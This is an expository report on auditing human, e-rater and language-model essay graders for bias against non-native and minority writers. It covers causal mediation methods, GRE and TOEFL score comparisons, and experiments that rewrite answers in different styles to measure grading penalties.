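Positivity is a problem in the low score band, where TOEFL11 has only 15 essays by German speakers and 29 by Hindi speakers, compared with 296 by Arabic speakers. The model put three of the 15 German speakers' essays in the right band, and two more correct placements would have raised its accuracy from 20% to 33%. The collection also omits family income and years of English study, which the auditor would need to make the groups comparable.

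### Evidence that would separate bias from quality

Gayed points out that if the offset turns out to be bias, a developer could correct it by recalibrating the marks. But if most of the gap reflects real differences in essay quality, adding 0.3 points to every Korean speaker's mark would be a mistake, because some of them would then get a higher mark than a German speaker with an equally good essay.

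ETS has not released the raw human scores for TOEFL11, which are the most useful missing data. With them, an auditor could compare Korean and German speakers whose essays both got 4.0, which would remove the effect of coarse bands.

But raw scores and the writers' first languages are available for the 480 training essays. In an earlier study, Gayed trained a version of the same model on 120 of these essays and tested it on the other 360, without looking at first language. If the split was roughly random, about 140 of the 360 were by East Asian-language writers and 80 by European-language writers. That should be enough to detect a 0.3-point gap between the groups at equal human scores. Checking for this gap would take little work and seems the obvious next step, though it would test a slightly different version of the model.

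Raw scores still contain rater error, so the auditor also needs a second set of ratings. The auditor would pick European-language and East Asian-language essays with the same original score and have several new raters mark each one without knowing that score or the model's. If the new raters also score the European-language essays 0.2 points higher, the model detected a real difference that the original scores missed. If they rate the two sets equally and the model doesn't, the model is biased relative to human raters. Assuming that the model's marks vary by about half a point among essays of equal quality, 175 essays from each set would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.15-point bias.

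The new raters could give separate marks for organisation, development and language. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that bias depends on the trait, so a single overall mark may hide a penalty that applies only to grammar. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examines both human and automated scores of a speaking test for differential item functioning. The same design would be useful here, because a developer needs to know whether the model added a bias or copied one from its raters.

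New raters may all share a dislike of Indian idiom or of essays that state their opinion late, however many raters the auditor hires. Their ratings would then agree with the model's, and the penalty would look like a difference in quality. New ratings also can't settle whether the rubric should reward American idiom. If they do reveal a bias, they won't show which feature of the essays caused it.

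More ratings of the same essay also don't give a good measure of the writer's ability, since someone who writes well about cars may have little to say about tour guides. ETS's *Using Generalizability Theory in Test Design* notes that scores on performance tasks vary with both the task and the rater, and extra raters reduce only the variation between raters. TOEFL11 has one essay per person. Blanchard and colleagues describe a smaller collection from the Cambridge First Certificate exam, with two essays from each of 1,244 people, actual scores, and grammatical errors marked by hand. If an auditor could get the writers' first languages, this collection would be better for testing whether particular errors lower some groups' scores too much.

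The other sections of the TOEFL measure candidates' ability separately from the essay. Lee, Breland and Muraki (2004), in *Comparability of TOEFL-CBT Writing Prompts for Different Native Language Groups*, used data from an older version of the test to match native speakers of East Asian and European languages on their combined reading, listening and grammar scores, then compared the two groups' essay scores on 81 topics. About a third of the topics showed a statistically significant difference between the groups, but Lee and colleagues judged all the effects too small to be important.

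This is only mildly reassuring about the human raters. The 2002 version of the study, *Comparability of TOEFL CBT Essay Prompts for Different Native Language Groups*, covers 262,034 essays and measures the size of an effect by R-squared, the share of variation in scores that it explains. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.85 points, a 0.3-point gap between two groups of equal size explains only about 3% of the variation. A gap as large as the one in Gayed's audit could therefore look negligible by this measure.

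Matching test takers on their scores in other sections also doesn't ensure that they write equally well. Two people with the same reading and listening scores may have had very different amounts of practice writing essays, and a lower mark for the one with less practice could be fair. An auditor could use the other sections to check whether the human scores look plausible, but would still need the second ratings to find out whether the model had marked a particular essay too low.

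## The e-rater essay scorer: known features and omitted mediators

Gayed measured how a language model's marks differed between first-language groups, but could not trace the differences to features of the essays. This is much easier with e-rater, an older scoring program from ETS, because its developers chose the features. The features include errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, the sophistication of the vocabulary, and average word length. Two more features describe structure by measuring the number of discourse elements (such as a thesis or a supporting point) and their average length. The developers fit the program to thousands of essays marked by human raters. It then scores a new essay by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results.

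These features are mediators. A writer's background can change her e-rater score only by changing at least one of them, so anyone with the features and weights can work out which features produce a group difference.

### Where e-rater and human raters disagreed

The GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, has an "issue" essay, in which people argue for a position on a general topic, and an "argument" essay, in which they criticise someone else's reasoning. Raters mark both on a six-point scale. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared human and e-rater scores on about 3,000 essays of each type. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The difference was smaller on the argument essays, but in the same direction. African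 American test takers averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters on the argument essays.

Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater® and Humans*, found the same exception in a much larger sample from 2009 and 2010. These are some of their results for issue essays:

| Test centre or ethnicity | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | Difference |
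| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |

The gap between e-rater and human scores is about 0.68 standard deviations for mainland China and no more than 0.1 for any other group. A tendency by e-rater to pull low marks towards the middle can't explain this, because test takers in Taiwan and Korea had even lower human averages and no such gap. Language is also an unlikely explanation, since people in Taiwan and mainland China share one.

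Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise long passages of generic, grammatical English. Human raters mark down off-topic text, but e-rater couldn't detect it. The smaller gap on argument essays fits this explanation, because memorised passages are harder to work into a reply to a specific argument. This evidence is indirect, but ETS has since developed software that finds passages shared between essays, which would allow a better test. If memorised text is the cause, the gap should mostly disappear among essays with no shared passages.

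Ramineni, Williamson and Weng examined the features and found that the Chinese issue essays were longer than average and had more language errors, but scored higher on organisation and vocabulary. Five expert raters then re-marked 90 of the Chinese issue essays on which e-rater and the original raters disagreed most, along with 313 argument essays by test takers from China and Taiwan and by African American test takers. Their review suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content.

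Human raters also seem to combine features differently from e-rater. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) describes human scoring as conditional and based on rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might never give more than 3 to an essay whose errors obscure its meaning, but in e-rater's sum, enough length and good vocabulary can make up for the errors. A ceiling of this kind is consistent with the narrow spread of human marks for the Chinese issue essays, which had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for Taiwan, Korea, Japan and India.

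The essays on which e-rater and human raters disagree most can suggest causes, but they can't show how much each cause contributes to the average gap. To calculate that, one would compare the groups' features at equal human scores and multiply each difference by e-rater's weight for that feature. ETS has everything it needs to do this.

Some of the credit for length may also be deserved. *E-rater® as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2014) describes a check on 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. The check used marks from one occasion to predict the score that human raters alone gave on the other. Two human marks per essay predicted that score to within half a point for 76.6% of people, one human mark combined with e-rater for 77.7%, and one human mark alone for 72.9%. So e-rater picks up something about writing skill that a single rater misses. But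 this result covers test takers as a whole, and repeating the check on those from mainland China would show whether their extra 0.45 points predicted anything.

The gap did little harm because the GRE used e-rater only to check human scores. If e-rater disagreed with the first human rater, a second person read the essay, and the reported score came from human raters alone.

### GPT-4o has no list of features

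Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) write in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that generative AI appeals to test makers partly because choosing and programming features takes a lot of work. But without those features, an auditor who finds a gap no longer has a list of possible causes.

Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, study scoring by a language model given no marked examples. The Hechinger Report gives results from a draft they wrote at ETS in June 2024. They had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, using the same six-point guide as the human raters. GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, while the raters gave 3.7. Its scores were about 0.9 points lower than the raters' for White, Black and Hispanic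 students, but about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students (3.2 instead of 4.3). Johnson and Zhang could not explain the larger gap for Asian American students.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o used a narrower range of marks. Suppose its mark rises by only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from the human raters, whoever wrote the essay. Asian American students averaged 0.6 points above the overall human average, so GPT-4o would put them 0.4 above its own average, at exactly 3.2. They would lose 1.1 points even though GPT-4o marked equally good essays the same way.

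That explanation also implies groups with low human marks should lose less than 0.9 points. In the rest of the same essay collection, Black students averaged about half a point below white students, so they should have lost about 0.17 points less, but the reported losses were similar. Compression at the top of the scale fits these results better. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. This difference would mostly affect the group with the most top marks. Comparing Asian American and other students' essays at each human score would settle much of the question.

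Other scoring programs have had the opposite tendency. The Hechinger Report mentions a scorer based on BERT, an earlier language model, that gave Asian Americans higher marks than human raters did on a reading test, and a 2012 finding that e-rater inflated the scores of TOEFL essays from mainland China, Korea and Taiwan. On the GRE issue essays, e-rater had almost no gap with human raters for Korea or Taiwan, and on the argument essays it gave test takers in Taiwan lower marks than human raters did. The direction and size of a gap therefore depend on the grader, the task and the group being graded, though these studies cover very different groups of people.

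In a more recent ETS study, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to score the other 12,875 essays in the collection. It marked every racial group too high, by between 0.15 and 0.18 standard deviations. Badola and colleagues describe the model as biased towards features of white students' writing because it agreed best with human raters on those students' essays. But it also inflated white students' marks the least, so its scores for them were more accurate rather than more inflated.

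They then added essays by GPT-4 and GPT-4o to the training data, written to resemble the work of students from every group except white students. This reduced the inflation for all groups, including white students, whose inflation fell from about 0.15 to between −0.01 and 0.08 even though none of the new essays imitated their work. The extra essays therefore seem to have lowered marks in general rather than corrected a bias against particular groups. Badola and colleagues don't know which property of the new essays was responsible. One possibility is length. The generated essays were mostly shorter than the students' own but had higher target scores, so they may have weakened the link between length and marks that the model had learned.

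Named features mainly make it easier to find out what went wrong in a grader, and don't necessarily make it fairer. Huang and Wilson (2025) tested three language models and PEG, a scorer built from features, on 541 essays from grades 3 and 4. The language models still had disparities for English learners, but PEG's were larger.

### Blaming grammar for the effect of length

Without a list of features, an auditor may settle on the wrong component. Suppose a grader's mark follows this invented formula:

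machine mark = 0.8 × (human mark) + 0.2 × (length)

Length is measured on a scale similar to that of the marks. At equal human marks, one group's essays are 0.6 units longer than the other's. If human raters give a 4 to two essays with lengths 4.0 and 4.6, the machine gives the first 3.2 + 0.80 = 4.00 and the second 3.2 + 0.92 = 4.12, a 0.12-point gap that comes entirely from length.

An auditor who hasn't recorded essay length suspects that grammar causes the score gap, because the groups make different kinds of errors. She names grammar as the irrelevant component and applies Suk and Lyu's formula, which gives 0.12 whichever name she gives the component. The developer retrains the grader to ignore grammar, and the gap stays at 0.12. Halving the weight on length would have reduced it to 0.06.

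Measuring grammar might not reveal the mistake. Suppose that, at equal human marks, each extra point on a grammar test goes with half a unit more length. The first group, which writes more, also scores 0.6 points higher on this test. If the auditor leaves length out of the analysis, she will find that each grammar point goes with a 0.1-point rise in the machine's mark, and will conclude that grammar explains 0.06 points of the gap. If she added length, she would find that grammar's true contribution is zero.

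Length is easy to add because a computer can count the words in any essay, but features that nobody has thought to measure are harder. Methods for explaining a model's output may suggest some of these features, but they don't suit every scoring task. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* did not apply them because the single overall mark was hard to interpret word by word.

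### Coaching that changes both ability and marks

In the invented formula, length affects the machine's mark but not the writer's ability. A variable that affects both is more troublesome. Attending a coaching school could be such a variable if the school teaches people to argue better as well as giving them passages to memorise. Statisticians call such a variable an *intermediate confounder* when the treatment (here, group membership) also influences it.

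Suppose a college wants to measure skill in argument, and one group gets more coaching on average than the other. Its members score 10 points higher in total, through four routes:

| Route from group to mark | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Group → mark (a habit of layout that the grader rewards) | 1 |
| Group → coaching → mark (memorised passages) | 4 |
| Group → coaching → ability → mark (better arguments) | 3 |
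| Group → ability → mark (other schooling) | 2 |

Five of the ten points come through ability, so the auditor should report the other five as an unfair advantage. But coaching fits neither of Suk and Lyu's components. If it belongs to the irrelevant component, that component changes ability. If it belongs to the relevant component, that component changes the mark by a route other than ability. Either way, one of the dismissible component conditions fails.

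Robins and colleagues offer three ways to proceed when the analyst has measured the intermediate variable. Each adds an assumption about which component controls it. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect*, point out that these assumptions change the question. In the coaching example, the results would be:

| Where the analyst puts coaching | Irrelevant component | Relevant component | Coaching |
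| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the relevant component | 1 | 9 | – |
| With the irrelevant component | 8 | 2 | – |
| In a component of its own | 1 | 2 | 7 |

None of these options divides the gap into five and five, because each keeps the two effects of coaching together. The third can still be useful. Chen and Lin apply it to a study of prenatal care and premature birth, where smoking is the intermediate variable. They divide care into help with smoking, prevention of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure), and everything else. A clinic could offer each part separately, so the effect of each is worth knowing even if these effects don't isolate everything that works through pre-eclampsia.

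Comparing applicants of equal ability doesn't give a gap of five points either. Suppose the first group averages one more unit of coaching, and each unit adds 3 points to ability and 4 points to the mark through memorised passages. Within each group, the standard deviation is one unit for coaching and about 5.5 points for ability. Matching on ability selects better-coached applicants from the less-coached group, as it did with private tuition, so the difference in coaching is only half a unit and the gap in marks is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. If the auditor also matches applicants on coaching, the gap falls to 1 point, because she has removed the advantage of memorised passages.

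In this example the effects add up, so an auditor who has measured coaching can estimate each arrow and add the 4 points to the 1. Chen and Lin prove a more general version of this for natural effects, the older approach that combines what happens to one person in two different worlds. Their result requires, among other things, that the direct effect of group membership be the same on average at every level of ability. Non-uniform bias, where the advantage grows or shrinks with ability, violates this requirement. No experiment can fully test the requirement, so relying on it loses the main advantage of separable effects.

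Chen and Lin also prove that a separable effect may not work through the mediator even without an intermediate confounder. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, better lessons would turn 30 weak arguers into strong ones and 10 strong arguers into weak ones. The other 60 would stay as they are, 40 strong and 20 weak, so the number of strong arguers would rise from 50 to 70.

Suppose the grader's decision depends on skill for only half of the applicants, all of them among the 60 whose skill wouldn't change. After the lessons, this half makes up 35 of the 70 strong arguers and 15 of the 30 weak ones, so an analyst would see no sign of confounding. The usual formula multiplies the 20 extra strong arguers by one half and gives 10 extra passes. But no applicant passes because the lessons changed her skill, since the lessons don't change the skill of anyone whose result depends on it.

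This is a problem for someone who wants to know how an effect works, but it matters less in an audit. Suk and Lyu want to know what would happen if somebody changed a component. Their formula still gives the effect of that change when its assumptions hold on average, even if it is unclear how the change produces it.

### Omitted mediators and dependence between worlds

Natural effects usually require cross-world independence, the assumption that failed in the knee-replacement example. Lai, Yu and Huang (2025) argue in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects* that when this assumption fails, it is because the model omits a mediator.

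To calculate a natural effect, the analyst combines the mark an applicant would get if she belonged to the first group with the ability she would have if she belonged to the second. She would get different amounts of coaching in the two cases, but if she is ambitious, she would get more than most people in both. Coaching affects her mark in the first case and her ability in the second, so the mark and the ability are related even though they come from different cases.

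Adjusting for coaching doesn't remove this link, because the records contain only the coaching she actually had. Adjusting does work for an ordinary confounder that group membership doesn't influence, such as her age, because it has the same value in both worlds. The link would also disappear if no unmeasured factor, such as ambition, connected her coaching in the two worlds.

Separable effects require only one world, in which an experimenter sets each component separately. Lai and colleagues show that the problem remains. If each component influences its own part of coaching, ambition can still affect both parts, and the dismissible component conditions fail. The practical advantage is that an experiment with separate components could expose this failure.

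The proposal is to include enough mediators in the model, just as researchers already try to measure enough confounders. This is good advice for an auditor, because teachers and test takers can help identify what else differs between the groups that could affect both ability and marks, whereas few people have opinions about independence between counterfactual worlds. But the data can't show that the list of mediators is complete, so the auditor has no rule for when to stop adding to it. The auditor also has to know how the mediators affect one another.

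The number of paths also grows quickly, and ten mediators in sequence give 1,024 possible paths from group to mark. A coarser version has only 11 effects, one for each mediator and one for everything that bypasses them. Separating all the paths requires stronger assumptions, including independence between parts of mediators that the analyst has already measured.

E-rater's features are a complete list of the mediators between the essay and the machine's score, so an auditor doesn't need to look for others there. The list leaves out influences from before the essay was written, such as coaching, and things that human raters noticed but e-rater didn't, such as irrelevant text. For GPT-4o, the mediators between essay and score are inside a neural network, and nobody has a ready-made list of them.

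An analyst can also avoid assuming cross-world independence by using *interventional effects*. The analyst gives each applicant an ability drawn at random from the other group, rather than the ability she would have had in that group. But Lai and colleagues note that the separate effects may not add up to the total gap, and that an effect can have the wrong sign even when its direction is the same for every individual.

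### Sensitivity analysis and proxy variables

An auditor who can't measure a suspected mediator can at least ask how strong it would have to be. Lai and colleagues suggest adding a hypothetical mediator to the model, as researchers already do with hypothetical confounders. In the simplest case, the hidden feature affects the machine's mark but not ability, and its effects add up. It then accounts for

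(effect of one unit on the mark) × (difference between the groups at equal human marks)

The table gives the difference between the groups that would explain a whole gap, for the invented grader and for e-rater's issue essays from mainland China:

| Effect of one unit on the mark | To explain 0.12 points | To explain 0.45 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.2 units | 4.5 units |
| 0.2 | 0.6 units | 2.25 units |
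| 0.5 | 0.24 units | 0.9 units |

If a unit is one standard deviation, two groups are very unlikely to differ by 4.5 units on anything. A single hidden feature could therefore explain the Chinese gap only if e-rater gave it a lot of weight. Several features acting together are a more plausible explanation, which fits what Ramineni, Williamson and Weng found. The calculation can rule out only weak explanations. For example, length with an effect of 0.2 or vocabulary with an effect of 0.5 could explain the 0.12 equally well.

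Adjusting for a hidden variable like coaching requires more guesses. To get from the 3-point gap at equal ability to the true 5 points, the auditor would have to estimate how much coaching raises ability, how much it raises marks directly, and how much it varies within each group. She would also have to repeat the analysis with the hidden variable as an ordinary confounder, since Lai and colleagues point out that the data often can't be used to tell a mediator from a confounder. With this many unknowns, the result may be a range that includes zero.

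*Proximal* methods replace some of this guesswork with data on proxy variables, which are imperfect signs of a hidden common cause. *Proximal Causal Inference for Conditional Separable Effects* (Park, Stensrud and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2024) extends these methods to the type of effect on which Suk and Lyu base general separable DIF. Earlier methods assumed that no unmeasured variable affected both the intermediate event (survival in the paper's cancer trial example, or ability in a test) and the outcome. The new method allows such variables if suitable proxies are available.

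Proximal methods usually need two kinds of proxy for a hidden cause. If the hidden cause is ambition, one proxy might be a teacher's report on the applicant's effort, which can't affect the mark directly because the grader never sees it. The other might be how long the applicant persists with an unrelated puzzle, provided that her group and her skill in argument affect this only through ambition. Both proxies must be related closely enough to ambition to be informative about it. An auditor has to defend these requirements from knowledge of the applicants, and most essay collections contain neither kind of proxy.

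Even with good proxies for ambition, a hidden cause of both ability and marks, auditors would still have to decide whether coaching belongs in the relevant component, the irrelevant one or a component of its own. The unfair advantage would be 1 point or 8, depending on that choice.

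## Rewritten answers: changing writing style while holding content fixed

Hidden causes such as coaching are a problem for an auditor who works from past essays, because she cannot control how the writers differ. She can avoid much of this problem by rewriting an essay to make the same argument in less idiomatic English, then submitting both versions to the grader. Both come from the same applicant, so differences in coaching or ambition cannot explain a difference in marks.

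This is much harder to do in a human test. A pupil who has had a lesson on basketball can't unlearn it, and a human rater who sees the same essay twice will probably recognise it. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone gives it a memory, so the auditor can submit fifty versions of an essay in separate sessions and the model will mark each one without reference to the others.

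If the construct is quality of argument, phrasing is what Suk and Lyu call the irrelevant component, and the auditor can assign it at random without changing anyone's first language. She then doesn't need their determinism assumption, because she knows which phrasing each version has. Their positivity assumption holds because every essay occurs in every phrasing, and their ignorability assumption holds because she, rather than the writer, chose the phrasing. But the rewrite must still leave the quality of the argument unchanged, which is one of the dismissible component conditions. To draw conclusions about real applicants, the auditor also needs the rewrite to change phrasing in the way that real applicants' phrasing differs.

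The experiment also needs far fewer essays than a comparison between groups, because it compares two versions of the same essay. If the difference in marks between the versions has a standard deviation of half a point on a ten-point scale, about 200 essays give an 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.1 points.

### Sixty answers in four styles

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tried this with mathematics, programming and essays. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 in each subject, in standard academic English. They also wrote three other versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language and one in non-native phrasing. For example, the non-native version of one mathematics answer includes "2x is becoming 8".

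Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all 240 answers from 1 to 10. Their instructions included a rubric and told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. The essays lost marks anyway:

| Average points lost on essays | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
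| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

In mathematics and programming, most of the differences were close to zero. The largest was in mathematics, where Qwen graded answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 points lower. This was the only statistically significant difference outside the essays (p = 0.017), and one false positive would not be surprising in 18 tests at the 5% level.

The larger essay penalties are too regular to be chance. Since the marks are whole numbers, the reported averages and effect sizes imply that Llama took exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 informal essays. Qwen took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing. Jadhav and colleagues describe Llama's effect size for informal essays (a Cohen's d of 4.25) as one rarely observed in behavioural research. It is that large partly because Cohen's d divides the average penalty by its spread, and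 the deduction hardly varied. The average penalty of 1.90 points is a better measure of the harm.

It is less clear that the essays' content stayed the same. Jadhav and colleagues wrote every version themselves and report no independent check. They also gave each question one human reference score, shared by all four versions, so nobody scored the argument in the informal essay separately. A writer turning careful prose into slang can easily lose a qualification or a link between two points.

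They conclude that instructions in the prompt are not enough to prevent the bias, which is true of the instructions they used. But every grading prompt included those instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions reduced the penalty. The essays might have lost three points without them.

### Newer models and milder rewrites

*Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as reviewers of scientific papers. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference: one in English typical of native writers, one in English typical of non-native writers, one confident and one cautious. The reviewers rated one version at a time on a scale from 1 to 10.

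Average ratings for native and non-native phrasing were identical to one decimal place for five models and differed by 0.1 for the sixth. This is fairly strong evidence that phrasing had little effect on ratings from most of the models. When four of them reviewed the same paper repeatedly, their ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 504 papers should be enough to detect an average difference of roughly 0.1 points. Gemini's ratings varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.24, so the experiment could have missed a difference of up to 0.2 points for Gemini.

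Macharla Vasu and colleagues also checked that the reviewers could detect the difference in phrasing. They told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, without mentioning native or non-native English. GPT-5.5 then rated the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, compared with 4.3 times for Claude and 2.2 times for Gemini. More audits should include this check. Without it, an audit may find no bias only because the rewrites were too subtle for the models to detect.

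These results may be consistent with the essay penalties. The non-native papers were grammatical and publishable, with a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, whereas the non-native essays had misused articles and phrases translated word for word. The newer models may be fairer, or the non-native features in the rewrites may have been milder. Running the 240 older answers through a current model would be an easy way to find out.

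Confidence had a much clearer effect, and all six models rated the confident versions higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 4.6 on average and the cautious ones 4.2. It rated only the confident version above the acceptance threshold for 21.0% of papers, and only the cautious version for 2.8%.

### From a grader's penalty to a gap between groups

A rewriting experiment measures how a grader responds to a particular change in the text. To calculate how much of the gap between groups that response explains, the auditor also needs to know how much the groups' real writing differs in the same respect. Suppose adding 20 unidiomatic phrases to an essay lowers its score by 8 marks out of 100. If real essays of equal quality from two groups differ by five such phrases on average, and each phrase lowers the score by the same amount, phrasing explains only 2 marks of the gap.

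Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that they altered all the answers in the same way, without matching how students at different levels write. Llama's penalty of 1.35 points therefore isn't an estimate of what an average non-native student would lose. An auditor could estimate that loss better by counting the same features in a collection of real essays, such as TOEFL11.

Conversely, a grader could ignore phrasing and still give one group lower marks for putting its opinion in the last paragraph. An auditor who tested only phrasing would miss this bias.

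### Crossing style with content quality

Jadhav and colleagues' original answers were all good ones, with reference scores between 7 and 10. A grader that gave every answer a 9 would therefore show no style bias in their experiment, although it would be useless. The auditor can deal with this by varying the quality of the content as well as the style, which gives four arms. Here are some invented mean marks out of 100:

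| | Strong argument | Weak argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idiomatic phrasing | 78 | 58 |
| Unidiomatic phrasing | 70 | 54 |

Unidiomatic phrasing lowers the grade of a strong argument by 8 marks and that of a weak one by 4, so the bias is non-uniform and hurts the people who argue best the most. It also narrows the gap between strong and weak arguments from 20 marks to 16.

If idiomatic phrasing and strong argument always occurred together in the college's records, an auditor would see only the scores of 78 and 54. Starting from the strong idiomatic essay, changing the phrasing first lowers the score by 8 marks, and then weakening the argument lowers it by another 16. If the argument is weakened first, the score falls by 20, and changing the phrasing then lowers it by 4. The total is 24 in either order, but the auditor can't work out either split without the scores from the other two arms.

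Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, ran a small experiment of this kind. They wrote 40 correct and 20 incorrect short answers to science and quantitative questions, each in Standard American English and in a version with second-language features such as missing articles. Three small open-weight models judged whether each answer was correct, with instructions to ignore grammar and fluency. The table shows the share of answers they accepted:

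| Grader | Correct, standard | Correct, second-language | Incorrect, standard | Incorrect, second-language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 30% | 25% |

Kamalov and colleagues say their measurement establishes that the bias exists, but Qwen's 5-point loss comes from two answers out of 40, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The probabilities behind Qwen's verdicts are better evidence. On average, it gave correct answers a 99.3% probability of being correct when they were in standard English and 93.9% when they were in the second-language version (p = 0.043).

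Mistral accepted every correct answer in both styles, but it also accepted 30% of the incorrect answers in standard English. Because it is so lenient, its equal treatment of correct answers is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

Even a small bias can matter if a tutoring program acts on it. In a simulation by Kamalov and colleagues, a tutor wrongly rejected 5% of one group's correct answers and gave those learners easier work as a result. They made about 9% less progress than equally able learners in the other group.

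### Testing a two-arm analysis

*Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) points out that a four-arm experiment can also test the dismissible component conditions assumed in an earlier analysis of two-arm records. To run such an experiment on an AI grader, the auditor only needs to rewrite and resubmit some essays, whereas running it on pupils would mean changing how some of them are taught.

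Suppose the college has independent ratings of how strong each applicant's argument is. The grader's average marks in the records are as follows:

| | Strong argument | Weak argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First language English | 78 | 58 |
| Other first language | 66 | 50 |

An auditor names phrasing as the only irrelevant component. She therefore attributes a loss of 12 marks to phrasing for strong essays and 8 for weak ones. If this is right, rewriting the English speakers' strong essays in the other applicants' phrasing should lower their average mark from 78 to 66. When she rewrites them, it falls only to 70.

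The prediction is off by 4 marks, so at least one of her assumptions is false. The groups' essays may also differ in layout, the independent ratings may have missed a real difference in the arguments, or her rewrites may be milder than real second-language English. The experiment doesn't show which, but she could test each one. Robins and colleagues had the same kind of comparison between prediction and experiment in mind for nicotine-free cigarettes.

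If the average had fallen to exactly 66, that would have supported her analysis but not proved it, because two errors can cancel out. For example, an exaggerated rewrite could offset a layout penalty she had overlooked.

The rewriting itself may also affect the mark. To check this, the auditor can include the original essays, much as Stensrud and colleagues include the original treatments in their six-arm trial. She asks for idiomatic rewrites of essays that are already idiomatic and compares their marks with those of the originals. If the average rises from 78 to 81, the rewriting added 3 marks.

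Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared the rewritten papers with the originals. The cautious versions scored significantly lower than the originals with all six models, but the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. Most of the effect therefore seems to be a penalty for caution, and an author who writes normally has less to gain from sounding bolder than the gap between the confident and cautious versions suggests.

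### Rewrites that change more than the style

Replacing words can change the content of even a short answer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a grader on student answers with typos, scanning errors, extra words and synonyms, and the synonyms made it least reliable. Some of the synonyms had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. In physics, for instance, "mass" and "weight" are different quantities, so a grader may be right to reject an answer when one replaces the other.

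Caution can also be part of the content. "The method may improve accuracy" makes a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy". Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep the scope and evidence of each claim, but the cautious versions scored lowest on an automatic measure of factual consistency (0.895, compared with at least 0.963 for the other versions). They also had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. Few authors would submit a paper with so much hedging, and a reviewer might reasonably take it as a sign that the authors doubted their results.

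A rewrite can also change a second feature by accident. The native versions had slightly more hedges than the non-native ones, 2.3 per thousand words compared with 1.5. Since hedging lowers ratings, this could have hidden a preference for native English, though probably only a small one. Claude's ratings fell by about 0.4 points with 12.8 extra hedges per thousand words, so 0.8 extra would lower them by around 0.025 points if each hedge had the same effect.

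Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a partial remedy, which they developed for models that score other models' answers. They found that a language model asked to change one attribute of a text also tends to fix typos and alter the tone or length. Their solution is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites with each other. Here is how this might work for an essay in second-language English that also contains typos:

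| Version | Phrasing | Typos | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Second-language | Yes | 60 |
| Rewrite | Idiomatic | No | 70 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Second-language | No | 65 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a penalty of 10 marks for phrasing. Comparing the two rewrites gives 5, because the other 5 marks came from fixing the typos.

The method gives the right answer if the accidental changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the mark simply adds to the effect of the style. The first condition was plausible in Reber and colleagues' example of changing a text from positive to negative, because GPT-4o fixed nearly all typos either way. It is much less plausible for second-language phrasing, because a model prompted to write like a learner may add errors as part of the imitation, and those errors are hard to separate from the style the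 auditor wants to study.

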